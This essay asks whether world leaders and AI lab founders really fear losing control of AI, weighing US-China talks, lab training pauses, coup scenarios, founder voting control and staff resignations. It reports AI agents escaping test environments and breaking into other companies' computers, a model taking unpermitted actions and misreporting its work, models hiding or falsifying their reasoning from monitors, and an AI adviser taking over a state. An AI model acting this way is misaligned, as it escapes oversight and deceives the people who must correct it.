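Chinese leaders also talk about keeping AI under control, but they use the word "controllable" in more than one sense. In April 2025 Xi Jinping held a study session on AI for the Politburo, the Communist Party's two dozen or so most senior officials. According to the official summary, he called for AI to be "safe, reliable and controllable" and for systems to give early warning of risks. He also called for "independent and controllable" chips and software, meaning that China shouldn't depend on foreign suppliers for them. Many uses of the word in Xi's speeches have nothing to do with machines escaping human control.

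Better evidence comes from the AI Safety Governance Framework that a Chinese standards committee published in September 2024. One future danger it lists is AI that acquires resources by itself, copies itself, seeks power and tries to take control from humans. So Chinese officials have at least allowed this idea into a government-backed document. But the framework can't show how seriously Xi takes the danger, because a committee of technical experts wrote it and the danger is one of many it lists.

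In January 2025, Chinese Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang said in Davos that a driver can't accelerate with confidence unless the brakes work. Chinese policy similarly treats safety as a way to go faster. That August, China's cabinet set targets for adoption of AI devices and agents of more than 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. A government that expected to lose control of AI within a few years probably wouldn't set such targets, although it might if it thought its systems were far from dangerous.

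Nobody outside the leadership knows what Xi says about AI in private, and no Chinese lawsuit has produced anything like the emails between OpenAI's founders. Unlike Trump, Chinese leaders treat losing control of AI as a legitimate worry, but so far their binding rules have mostly dealt with dangers to the Party.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed

Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to begin talks on AI, the first under Trump's administration, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). When Xi visited Washington in September, the two governments announced a regular dialogue about AI's risks and benefits, and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other.

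The United States and China don't agree on what to call their AI dialogue. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House named it the U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue and said both leaders had accepted the new term. China's foreign ministry said that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. The reply was a polite way of not adopting the term, and a Chinese spokesman kept using "artificial intelligence".

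The disagreement between China and the United States about who should make the rules matters more. Chinese spokesman Guo Jiakun said China wanted the United Nations at the centre of AI governance, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. At a summit of Pacific leaders in Shenzhen in November, Trump rejected any global regulation that might control or restrain AI, though he admitted the technology had some bad elements, Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ* (2026) reports.

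The incident channel is the most practical part of the agreement, but the White House announcement gave no starting date and didn't specify which incidents would count or what information each side would share, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek news report. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo suggests that the channel could be used if an AI agent broke into computers in either country. He points out that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, because it can't warn the other about incidents it doesn't know about.

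Suppose an American AI agent escapes from a test and shuts down a hospital in Shanghai. Beijing might take it for an attack and retaliate. If the two governments had a communication channel, Washington could explain the accident within an hour, provided that the company had told Washington and that Beijing believed the explanation. Both governments would benefit from the channel even if neither believes in superintelligence.

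Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who has led the American side in talks with China, seems to take loss of control more seriously than Trump does. Yeni Şafak reports that Bessent listed uncontrollable AI agents as a possible topic for the talks, along with the spread of cyber and biological weapons to terrorists and other groups. In November he said he expected the two countries to compare ways of testing models before release and "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

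After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, Bessent announced that they had agreed on a role for humans in all military decisions that involve AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). He said on television that AI shouldn't be "autonomous for major military actions", but he didn't define "major" (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). In the Chinese account, Xi asked more generally for AI to remain "under human control". Biden and Xi had agreed more narrowly in 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

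A ruler doesn't have to believe in a robot uprising to agree to human control of the military. An army that can attack without orders is dangerous to the leader who is supposed to give them, whether a general or a machine sends it into action. Human control also protects whoever is already in charge. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that "as long as you and I are in charge" they would never have a problem, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

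Meanwhile, both governments treated AI as something to win. Three days before the meeting, Washington announced that companies would need licences to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, to stop Chinese firms from using data centres there (HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*). Chinese state media and commentators had attributed Washington's interest in AI talks to fear that China was getting ahead (Asia Times, 2026). People who interpret a proposal for safety talks this way will tend to see it as a sign of weakness.

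But Trump's conduct suggests that he sees AI as an extremely valuable industry in which America must stay ahead. It doesn't suggest that he thinks superintelligence will soon decide who rules the world. He put off tougher chip limits before the trip, and he said he might let China buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the best. Someone who thought the first country to build superintelligence could overpower the rest would be unlikely to bargain over chips alongside soybeans.

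### Whether AI would capture a dictator or free him

In *Nexus* (2024), the historian Yuval Noah Harari argues that dictators should fear AI more than elected leaders do. An AI trying to take power in a democracy would have to get past the legislature, the courts, state governors and the press, but in a dictatorship it would only have to win the trust of one suspicious man. Harari imagines an algorithm that wakes a dictator to warn him that his defence minister is about to kill him, and asks for permission to strike first. The dictator risks death if he ignores the warning, but if he always believes such warnings, the algorithm effectively rules the country.

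Harari's historical example is the Roman emperor Tiberius, who withdrew to the island of Capri and came to depend on Sejanus, the commander of his guard, for news of Rome. Sejanus fed the emperor's fear of plots and became the most powerful man in the city. Harari adds that dictators rule through terror, which doesn't work on an AI because it has no family to threaten and can't be sent to a prison camp.

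Democracy's advantage over dictatorship in resisting an AI takeover depends on institutions being independent, and much of it is lost if every branch relies on one company's AI. Suppose an AI adviser has a 30% chance of winning any one official's complete trust. If a dictator is the only official who matters, it has a 30% chance of taking over. If it needs a president, a chief justice and a leader of the legislature, and each decides independently, its chance is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%. But if all three take advice from copies of the same model, they will probably make the same mistakes, and its chance could be much closer to 30%.

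By contrast, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by the research group Forethought, that AI could let a small group, or even one person, seize or keep power without the help of soldiers and officials. Chan and colleagues also make this argument.

They describe three ways this could happen. A head of state could replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems that obey him personally instead of the law. Someone at a laboratory could secretly train a model to be loyal to him, and that model could pass the loyalty on to later models it helped build, which could then spread through the government and army. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan a coup, develop weapons and carry out cyberattacks that nobody else could match.

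A dictator would see replacing the people around him with AI as protection. The political scientist Milan Svolik, in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), counted 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Insiders removed 205 of them in coups, while popular uprisings removed about a tenth. The people most likely to overthrow a dictator are his own guards and officials, and AI could replace both.

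Suppose a dictator faces a 5% chance each year of losing power to insiders, which gives him about a 60% chance of lasting ten years. An AI guard cuts the risk from insiders to 1% a year but adds a 2% chance each year that the AI, or whoever built it, turns against him. His total risk is then about 3% a year, and his chance of lasting ten years rises to 74%. If the risk from the AI is really 6% a year, his chance falls to 48%. He can estimate the risk from insiders from what happened to other dictators, but he has no similar record for AI guards, and the AI may be the one advising him.

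Harari is right that a dictator who hands his security to AI has only the AI left to fear, and that he might not see the threat coming. But Davidson and his co-authors better explain why he would do it anyway. Economists have found that rulers block technologies that weaken their hold on power, but AI at first seems to strengthen it. The danger to him appears later, when he has nobody else to turn to. When Tiberius moved against Sejanus, the commander of his guard, he sent another officer, Macro, to take over. A ruler whose whole guard runs on one AI would have nobody else to send.

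The two arguments also support some of the same precautions. Davidson and his co-authors want developers to train AI to refuse to help with coups, experts to test it for hidden loyalties, and governments to stop any one official from controlling too many military systems. The White House Accord's requirement to monitor "alignment" might cover hidden loyalties, but its four layers don't mention them or coups. A model that served its company's chief executive perfectly might pass an audit that checked only whether it behaved as the company intended.

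### What surveys of leaders can show

Nobody seems to have published a survey of heads of government on whether they expect to lose control of AI. They would probably refuse to take part, and if they agreed, their answers would be as guarded as their speeches. Existing surveys of less powerful officials are mostly about more familiar problems.

*Local US Officials' Views on the Impacts and Governance of AI* (2025), by Sophia Hatz and colleagues, reports surveys of local policymakers from 2022 and from 2023, after ChatGPT came out. The officials expected AI to increase surveillance, misinformation and political polarisation, and many didn't feel informed enough to make decisions about it. Most supported federal oversight. Local officials have very little say over whether anyone builds superintelligence, so the surveys are better evidence of how prepared governments are than of how powerful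 people see their own future.

For its *Global Risks Report 2026*, the World Economic Forum surveyed more than 1,300 experts and leaders from business, government, universities and other organisations. They ranked "adverse outcomes of AI technologies" 30th among the risks of the next two years but fifth over the next ten. This suggests that they expect AI's worst effects to come later, which would give a politician facing an election little reason to act now. But "adverse outcomes" covers everything from lost jobs to extinction, and the published rankings don't show which the respondents had in mind.

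Petitions show more clearly what people will publicly support, though not how common an opinion is. The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute released in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that people can build it safely and keep it under control, and strong public support for doing so. Its unusual mix of signatories includes Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist; Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser; Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff; and Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland. Prince Harry and his wife Meghan also signed, as did Harari, the businessmen Richard Branson and Steve Wozniak, and Paolo Benanti, a friar who has advised the Vatican on AI.

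Bannon and Rice both signed, which makes it hard to dismiss the fear as partisan. But most of the famous political signatories had already left office, and the business leaders didn't run frontier AI labs. None of them had to weigh signing against beating China or keeping a company alive. Retired officials may be more honest because they have less to lose, or they may just find it easier to ask for a ban they won't have to enforce.

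Serving politicians in Britain have been more willing to sign. By December 2025, more than 100 parliamentarians had backed ControlAI's campaign for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. Most of them were backbenchers or members of the House of Lords, and the government still hadn't introduced a bill.

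## What founders and laboratories do

A retired politician gives up almost nothing by signing a petition, and a founder can express worry in an interview without interrupting their work. A laboratory that stops training, however, loses time, and a researcher who resigns may lose a fortune. But a sacrifice is evidence of a belief only if people without that belief would have been less likely to make it. If a company whose leaders did not fear AI would also have paused because its lawyers insisted, the pause is weak evidence of what leaders believe.

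### Pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

In 2026, AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing broke into other organisations' computers, most seriously those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then stopped some of its training twice.

On August 18, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with rewards) for models it was preparing to release. It also held back its largest planned training run until August 28. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company was moving resources to safety.

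In September a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. This time OpenAI stopped both training its most capable models and running them internally. The pause lasted 11 days and ended on October 1, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

OpenAI used those days to have teams of agents try to escape their test environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in OpenAI's software, got out, moved between systems and reached the internet. OpenAI says it fixed what they found. In a separate review, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had patched this kind of flaw too, but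 that METR and Redwood hadn't checked the repairs.

Even if OpenAI had trained nothing during both pauses, it would have lost about 25 days, or 7% of a year. It also had reasons to stop besides fear of losing control, since its agents had just attacked another company and any management would want to prevent a second attack. Suppose an observer thinks OpenAI's leaders are equally likely to fear losing control or not to. If fearful leaders would pause after such an incident 90% of the time, and those who were only embarrassed would pause 70% of the time, the pause should raise the observer's estimate that the leaders are fearful only from 50% to 56%.

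The September decision to stop internal use is better evidence of a fear of losing control than the August pause, because it deprived OpenAI's own researchers of their best tools. But an agent used only inside the company can still break into computers outside it, so fear of lawsuits might have been enough to prompt the decision.

OpenAI also cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to its flagship model. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) adds that OpenAI was unhappy with how the model reported its work to users.

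The replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on November 17, so customers waited between two and a half and seven weeks longer for a new flagship. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026), a Japanese news report, reports that by then Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had overtaken the older GPT-6 Astra on some coding tests, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had passed it on an overall index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 62 on that index, ahead of Carbon's 60 but behind Fable's 65. OpenAI may have lost some customers in those weeks, but it could still sell GPT-6 Astra and the smaller GPT-6.1 Sol.

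Commercial interest can explain the cancellation without fear of superintelligence. A firm that uses an AI agent to do its accounts doesn't want the agent to exceed its authority and then describe its work badly. OpenAI was also raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and announced the delay a day before AI executives were due to meet Trump, so a new scandal would have cost it far more than a few weeks of lost sales.

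It is harder to judge how much Anthropic has given up by showing restraint. In an August post, it said it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused some of its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. To improve security, it also delayed one recent model's pre-training, the stage in which a model learns patterns from a huge collection of data. But it released Claude Opus 5.5 in September and Fable 5.2 soon afterwards, so customers would hardly have noticed the pauses.

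Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), a Brazilian news report, notes that by late November neither company had announced a general halt to releases. Both of OpenAI's pauses had ended. It resumed training on October 1 but didn't announce this until October 23, so a rival that had stopped because OpenAI had would not have known for three weeks that OpenAI had started again. Founders who are willing to stop if others do need to know sooner when the others resume.

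### Models that stay inside the company

OpenAI and Anthropic both have unreleased models that are much more capable than anything they sell. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees no longer believe these models can be released safely. Her sources are more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. Some think researchers can solve the problem, while others want training of new models to stop.

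The employees have technical reasons. Reinforcement learning makes models more capable but also better at cheating for a reward, which can include getting round safety rules. Researchers have relied on a model's written reasoning to catch it misbehaving, but the sources told Mills that the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version for the people watching.

Some employees also fear that executives will put profit ahead of safety. Two dozen anonymous people can't show how widely their colleagues share that fear, and worried employees are the most likely to talk to a reporter. Still, neither company disputed in its reply that the doubts exist. OpenAI mentioned new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us".

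One proposal is to keep the strongest models inside the companies and sell only products built with them. This would keep dangerous abilities away from criminals, but a model that customers can't use can still write code, run experiments and help design its successor. Some researchers interviewed by Field and colleagues expected laboratories to keep their strongest models internal anyway, because doing so would also save scarce computing power and avoid helping competitors.

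Withholding a model from the public doesn't prove restraint. A laboratory that feared losing control would limit what the model could do internally, as OpenAI briefly did in September, while one that mainly feared its rivals would keep the model from the public but use it as much as possible. Anthropic's spokesperson conceded the main point, telling Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

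Mills's article also bears on whether talk of danger is good marketing. In early trading on the day it appeared, Anthropic's shares fell below their listing price for the first time, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. Other news could have moved the price. But Democratic politicians also responded by demanding more oversight of the laboratories, which companies don't usually want from their marketing.

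### Calls to pace the frontier

On September 12, Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay calling for a slowdown. He asked laboratories to let outside evaluators work inside them, to coordinate how fast they advance, and to support cooperation between governments. Anthropic committed only to hosting the evaluators. Altman agreed with the essay and promised to match that commitment, and Musk posted "Dario is right". Zuckerberg suggested that the industry didn't need a general slowdown.

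Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They’ve Built Something So Dangerous* (2026) quotes Amodei as writing that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", but also that this "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Anthropic's launch of Opus 5.5 ten days later was therefore consistent with what he wrote, but he didn't specify a pace, so nobody can tell whether the company has kept its word.

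The companies have followed through most on outside scrutiny. Anthropic gave METR real access for an assessment, and OpenAI did the same for a review by METR and Redwood. But METR had started its work at Anthropic before Amodei published the essay, and Anthropic redacted the report.

Staff at AI companies also signed a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, which had more than 1,100 signatures at its launch and later 1,386. The signers far outnumber Mills's two dozen anonymous sources, and they gave up anonymity by signing. They didn't risk much, though, when several of their chief executives were asking for something similar.

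A threat to leave would be stronger evidence. OpenAI's staff made one in November 2023, when more than 700 of about 770 employees said they might quit unless the board reinstated Altman. Many of them owned shares that would have lost much of their value in a mass resignation. Employees evidently have the power to change a laboratory's course when they want to, though in this case they used it to reinstate the chief executive.

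Developers made little progress on coordination until November 22, when OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a shared measure for comparing their models. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) wants developers to use perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next fragment of text (lower is better). They would agree not to go below a certain score until people could better understand and monitor what AI does.

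Pachocki published OpenAI's scores on a logarithmic scale. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-4 typically gave the correct next fragment of text a probability of about 40%. At 0.76, where the probability would be about 47%, a model began solving open mathematical problems that OpenAI had been setting. Pachocki expects further "transformative" abilities at around 0.68 to 0.7, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026).

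Publishing these figures lets competitors see where OpenAI stands, which Pachocki accepted because he thought shared safety measures were more urgent. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, however, knowing everyone's capability usually makes a race more dangerous. Researchers who often criticise the laboratories were impressed. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi thanks the company and quotes a METR employee who calls the data "amazingly valuable to the public".

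Whether the limit would help or hurt OpenAI depends on whether it is behind or ahead of its rivals. If developers agreed to stop at 0.70, a laboratory already at 0.71 would have to stop almost at once, while one at 0.80 could keep training until it caught up. Outsiders can't tell where OpenAI stands, because rivals haven't published comparable scores and each company tests its models on different data.

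Perplexity also measures only part of a model's ability. thezvi notes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from later stages of training and from teaching models to reason at length, which perplexity doesn't measure. A laboratory could therefore obey the limit and still build a much more capable AI. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) reports that the proposal doesn't specify what improvement in monitoring would be enough to lift the limit, or who would check it. Altman called for developers to agree on common limits, but no other developer appears to have done so.

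### Going faster anyway

Neither company has stopped automating its research. Pachocki warned that AI could help make fundamental advances in training methods as soon as 2027, and that safety work could fall behind them. OpenAI is one of the companies most likely to make those advances, and it already has an internal model that scores higher than GPT-6.2.

The laboratories have a safety argument for automation. If alignment is too hard for people to solve in time, they need AI to help, and Anthropic's agents have already made progress on one alignment problem. But the same agents can speed up every other kind of research. A company acting mainly on this argument would put most of its automated labour into safety, but outsiders can't see how Anthropic or OpenAI divides that labour.

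Anthropic also weakened a promise that would have forced it to slow down. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed the company to pausing training if its safety measures fell behind what its models could do. Version 3.0, effective February 24, 2026, dropped that unconditional pledge. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

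Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that it wouldn't help anyone for Anthropic to stop by itself if competitors were racing ahead. The company argued that if careful developers stopped and others didn't, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose the chance to study the most advanced models. Anthropic now publishes regular risk reports and a plan for improving its safety work.

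This is the same choice the founder faced, with a high chance that rivals will build regardless of what he does. The argument is reasonable, but it was just as reasonable in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise and already had competitors. The company now has much more to lose by keeping the promise.

Critics worry about laboratories having no fixed point at which to stop. Chris Painter of METR told *Time* that danger could build up gradually without any single moment setting off an alarm. A promise to pause only when ahead also fails just when a pause would be most useful. If three laboratories were within two months of one another, and each would pause only with a six-month lead, all three would train the next model even if they all thought it might be catastrophic. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the leader takes the fewest safety precautions when its lead is narrow.

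Risk reports are a weak replacement for a promise to stop, since METR judged that Anthropic's August report understated how fast the company's research was accelerating. To its credit, Anthropic paused some training that summer even though its new policy left it freer to continue. That suggests its leaders can still choose to slow down, at least for a few weeks, but the old pledge was meant for times when they wouldn't want to.

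### Who keeps the votes

When Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, its seven founders arranged to keep control. An entity called Founder LLC holds one special share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. Each founder has one vote inside it, so any four can decide how to vote that share. The other investors can't outvote it even if they all vote together (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*).

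Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that the founders' ordinary shares give each of them another 1.6% of the votes, so all seven together have about 61%. The special share's votes don't shrink if the founders sell stock. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* reports a warning in the prospectus that the founders' interests may differ from those of other shareholders.

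Anthropic's founders don't fully control the company, because a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects and can remove a majority of its directors. The company intends the trust to have five independent trustees, with expertise in subjects such as AI safety and national security. Financial Express describes the trust as a way to keep Anthropic from pursuing only profit. In principle, the trust could install a board that dismissed Amodei against the founders' wishes, but its willingness to do so hasn't been tested.

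*Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares the arrangement with those at other founders' companies. At Meta, Zuckerberg has about three-fifths of the votes with roughly an eighth of the shares, so he doesn't need anyone else's agreement. Musk had about 79% of the votes at SpaceX, according to filings from before it took over xAI. By comparison, Anthropic's founders have limited one another's power. Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president, need the support of two more founders to use the special share.

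No founder holds a controlling block of votes at OpenAI. Since OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation has appointed the directors of the for-profit company and can replace them. But nearly the same people sit on both boards, so the foundation's directors are largely supervising themselves.

A founder has several reasons to want voting control. It protects his job and lets him refuse a takeover by a rival he thinks is reckless. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) suggests that it could also protect long-term research from investors who want faster returns. A founder who feared losing control of AI might need the votes to delay a profitable model. All of these motives lead to the same share structure, so it isn't evidence for any one of them over the others.

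How the founders use their votes will be more informative. Anthropic's founders can no longer say that impatient shareholders forced them to hurry, because shareholders can't remove them. But the founders still need investors' money for computers, and investors can refuse to buy more shares.

The founders' planned share sales are weak evidence of what they expect. Each planned to sell about 3.4 million shares in the listing, or 1.4% of his or her holding, and keep the rest. People who were sure that AI would soon kill everyone or make property worthless would have no reason to keep so much stock. But selling more would have alarmed investors, and 1.4% of a stake that size is already more money than most people could spend. The founders may think catastrophe is quite possible and still keep their shares in case they stay valuable.

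### Bunkers and brain implants

Ilya Sutskever reportedly told colleagues at OpenAI, "We're definitely going to build a bunker before we release AGI." The remark comes from *Empire of AI*, a 2025 book by the journalist Karen Hao, and many articles about frightened billionaires repeat it. In Hao's account, Sutskever was afraid of what other people would do. He explained that governments would badly want the technology, so its core scientists would need protection. Hao relied on someone who was present, and there is no evidence that OpenAI built a bunker.

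Altman's supplies are better documented, because he listed them himself to *The New Yorker* in 2016. The list includes guns, gold, antibiotics, potassium iodide, gas masks and land in Big Sur, California. Harrison Dupré quotes it in *Numerous Billionaires Preparing for End of Society* and presents it as preparation for an AI catastrophe. But potassium iodide protects the thyroid from radiation, antibiotics treat infections, and Altman talked about engineered viruses and nuclear war as well as hostile AI in the *New Yorker* interview. He said in 2023 that none of the supplies would help if AGI went wrong.

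Zuckerberg is building an underground space of about 5,000 square feet, which he calls a "little shelter", at his estate in Hawaii. The idea that he is building it because he fears AI is a guess, and it could instead be for hurricanes. Peter Thiel is a citizen of New Zealand and owns property there. Harrison Dupré claims that Thiel intends to flee there if society collapses, but this is harder to confirm.

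These precautions would be weak evidence even if the motive for them were clear, because they cost their owners so little. A man with $200 billion who spends $20 million on a shelter spends the same share of his wealth as someone with $200,000 who spends $20 on a torch and some tinned food. A shelter is also useful in a flood, a riot or a war, and it probably wouldn't protect its owner from a superintelligence that was trying to kill him.

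Work on brain implants is more consistent with a fear of AI. In his 2017 essay *The Merge*, Altman argued that joining with machines was probably humanity's best hope, because two species that both want to dominate the planet will end up in conflict. He later co-founded Merge Labs, which works on connecting brains to computers. In January 2026 it announced about $250 million in funding from investors including OpenAI. Musk gives a similar reason for Neuralink, which he co-founded in 2016.

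So far brain-computer interfaces help people with severe disabilities, who are also an obvious market for them. Neuralink reported in 2024 that its first patient could control a cursor at 8 bits per second, while its engineers managed about 10 with an ordinary mouse. That is a great help to a man paralysed from the shoulders down, but far from enough to keep up with a superintelligence. A faster connection wouldn't solve the main problem. If an AI thinks a thousand times faster than its owner and understands more, the owner will still slow it down, however quickly they exchange messages.

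A merger would also give the AI a direct connection to its owner's brain. An owner who trusted the AI and feared being left behind might want that, but it would be a terrible idea if he thought the AI was hostile. Altman and Musk have both talked about hostile AI, so their interest in implants suggests that they also fear becoming irrelevant. It may equally suggest that they just like starting technology companies.

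### People who left

Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023, at 75, to talk freely about the dangers of AI. He said he partly regretted his life's work, but that Google had acted responsibly. He had sold a company to Google ten years earlier and was past the usual age of retirement, so leaving cost him little money. It may still have been hard for him to say publicly that the research that made him famous could be a disaster.

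Several people left OpenAI in 2024 over safety or trust. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence in the company, refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it. He expected this to cost him shares that made up about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI later dropped the condition and let him keep them, but his refusal is still strong evidence because he expected to lose the money when he refused.

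Other departures are better explained by fear of one company or its leaders than by fear of AI itself. Jan Leike, who helped to lead OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligence, complained that safety had taken second place to products, then joined Anthropic within weeks. Sutskever, who had voted to remove Altman in 2023, left and founded Safe Superintelligence, which is also trying to build superintelligence. Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI in much the same way a few years earlier. Worried researchers who leave to start a laboratory can no longer criticise their old employer from inside, and they add to the competition it faces.

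Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026, about two months before the company listed its shares. NDTV reported that he left before his equity vested. This makes his warning more credible than one from somebody who stayed to collect their shares, but he could be sincere and still be wrong about the danger.

Some colleagues agreed with him in public and kept their jobs. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, quote Evan Hubinger as saying that Anthropic doesn't yet have a plan to align superintelligence and isn't "clearly on track" to get one. Samuel Marks, who works on supervising AI at the company, said that more senior staff tend to be more concerned. If he's right, the people with the most stock tend to be the most worried, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that money stops them from seeing the danger. But seniority may simply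 reflect who joined first, and Anthropic's earliest employees already worried about AI.

It isn't clear that a frightened employee should leave. If Hubinger resigned, Anthropic could replace him with somebody less worried, which would make the company more dangerous. Coxon's resignation probably did little to slow Anthropic's research, but it got the staff's fears onto national television, which would have been difficult from inside the company.

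### What each act cost

Most of these acts fit more than one motive. The readings below are the most plausible ones.

| Act | Cost | As fear of AI | As fear of rivals | As commercial interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's training pauses | At most about 25 days of training | Its agents kept escaping, and it also stopped internal use in September | Poor fit, since rivals could catch up | Avoids lawsuits and regulation |
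| Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra | A few weeks without a new flagship | The model did things without permission | Poor fit, since rivals overtook GPT-6 Astra | Customers don't want an agent that exceeds its authority |
| Anthropic's pauses | Delays to some training and tests | Riskier training stopped first | Poor fit | Protects a reputation for safety |
| "We Must Pace the Frontier" | Little, as it sets no speed limit | Asks everyone to slow down | Would slow competitors too | Good publicity before a share offering |
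| Publishing perplexity scores | Tells competitors where OpenAI stands | A first step towards a shared limit | A limit might hold back whoever is ahead | Good publicity, at the price of a trade secret |
| Dropping the pause pledge | Some loss of trust | Keeps a careful laboratory at the frontier | Strong fit | Lets Anthropic keep selling new models |
| Keeping founders' votes | Perhaps a lower share price | Lets founders delay a profitable model | Prevents a hostile takeover | Protects founders' jobs and power |
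| Bunkers and supplies | A tiny part of a fortune | Poor fit, since they probably wouldn't work | Sutskever feared governments | None |
| Brain implants | Hundreds of millions of dollars, partly from other investors | A way to keep up with AI | Little | A large medical market |
| Resignations | From very little to most of a family's wealth | Best fit for Hinton, Kokotajlo and Coxon | Sutskever and Leike went on to rival laboratories | A new company or job, for some |
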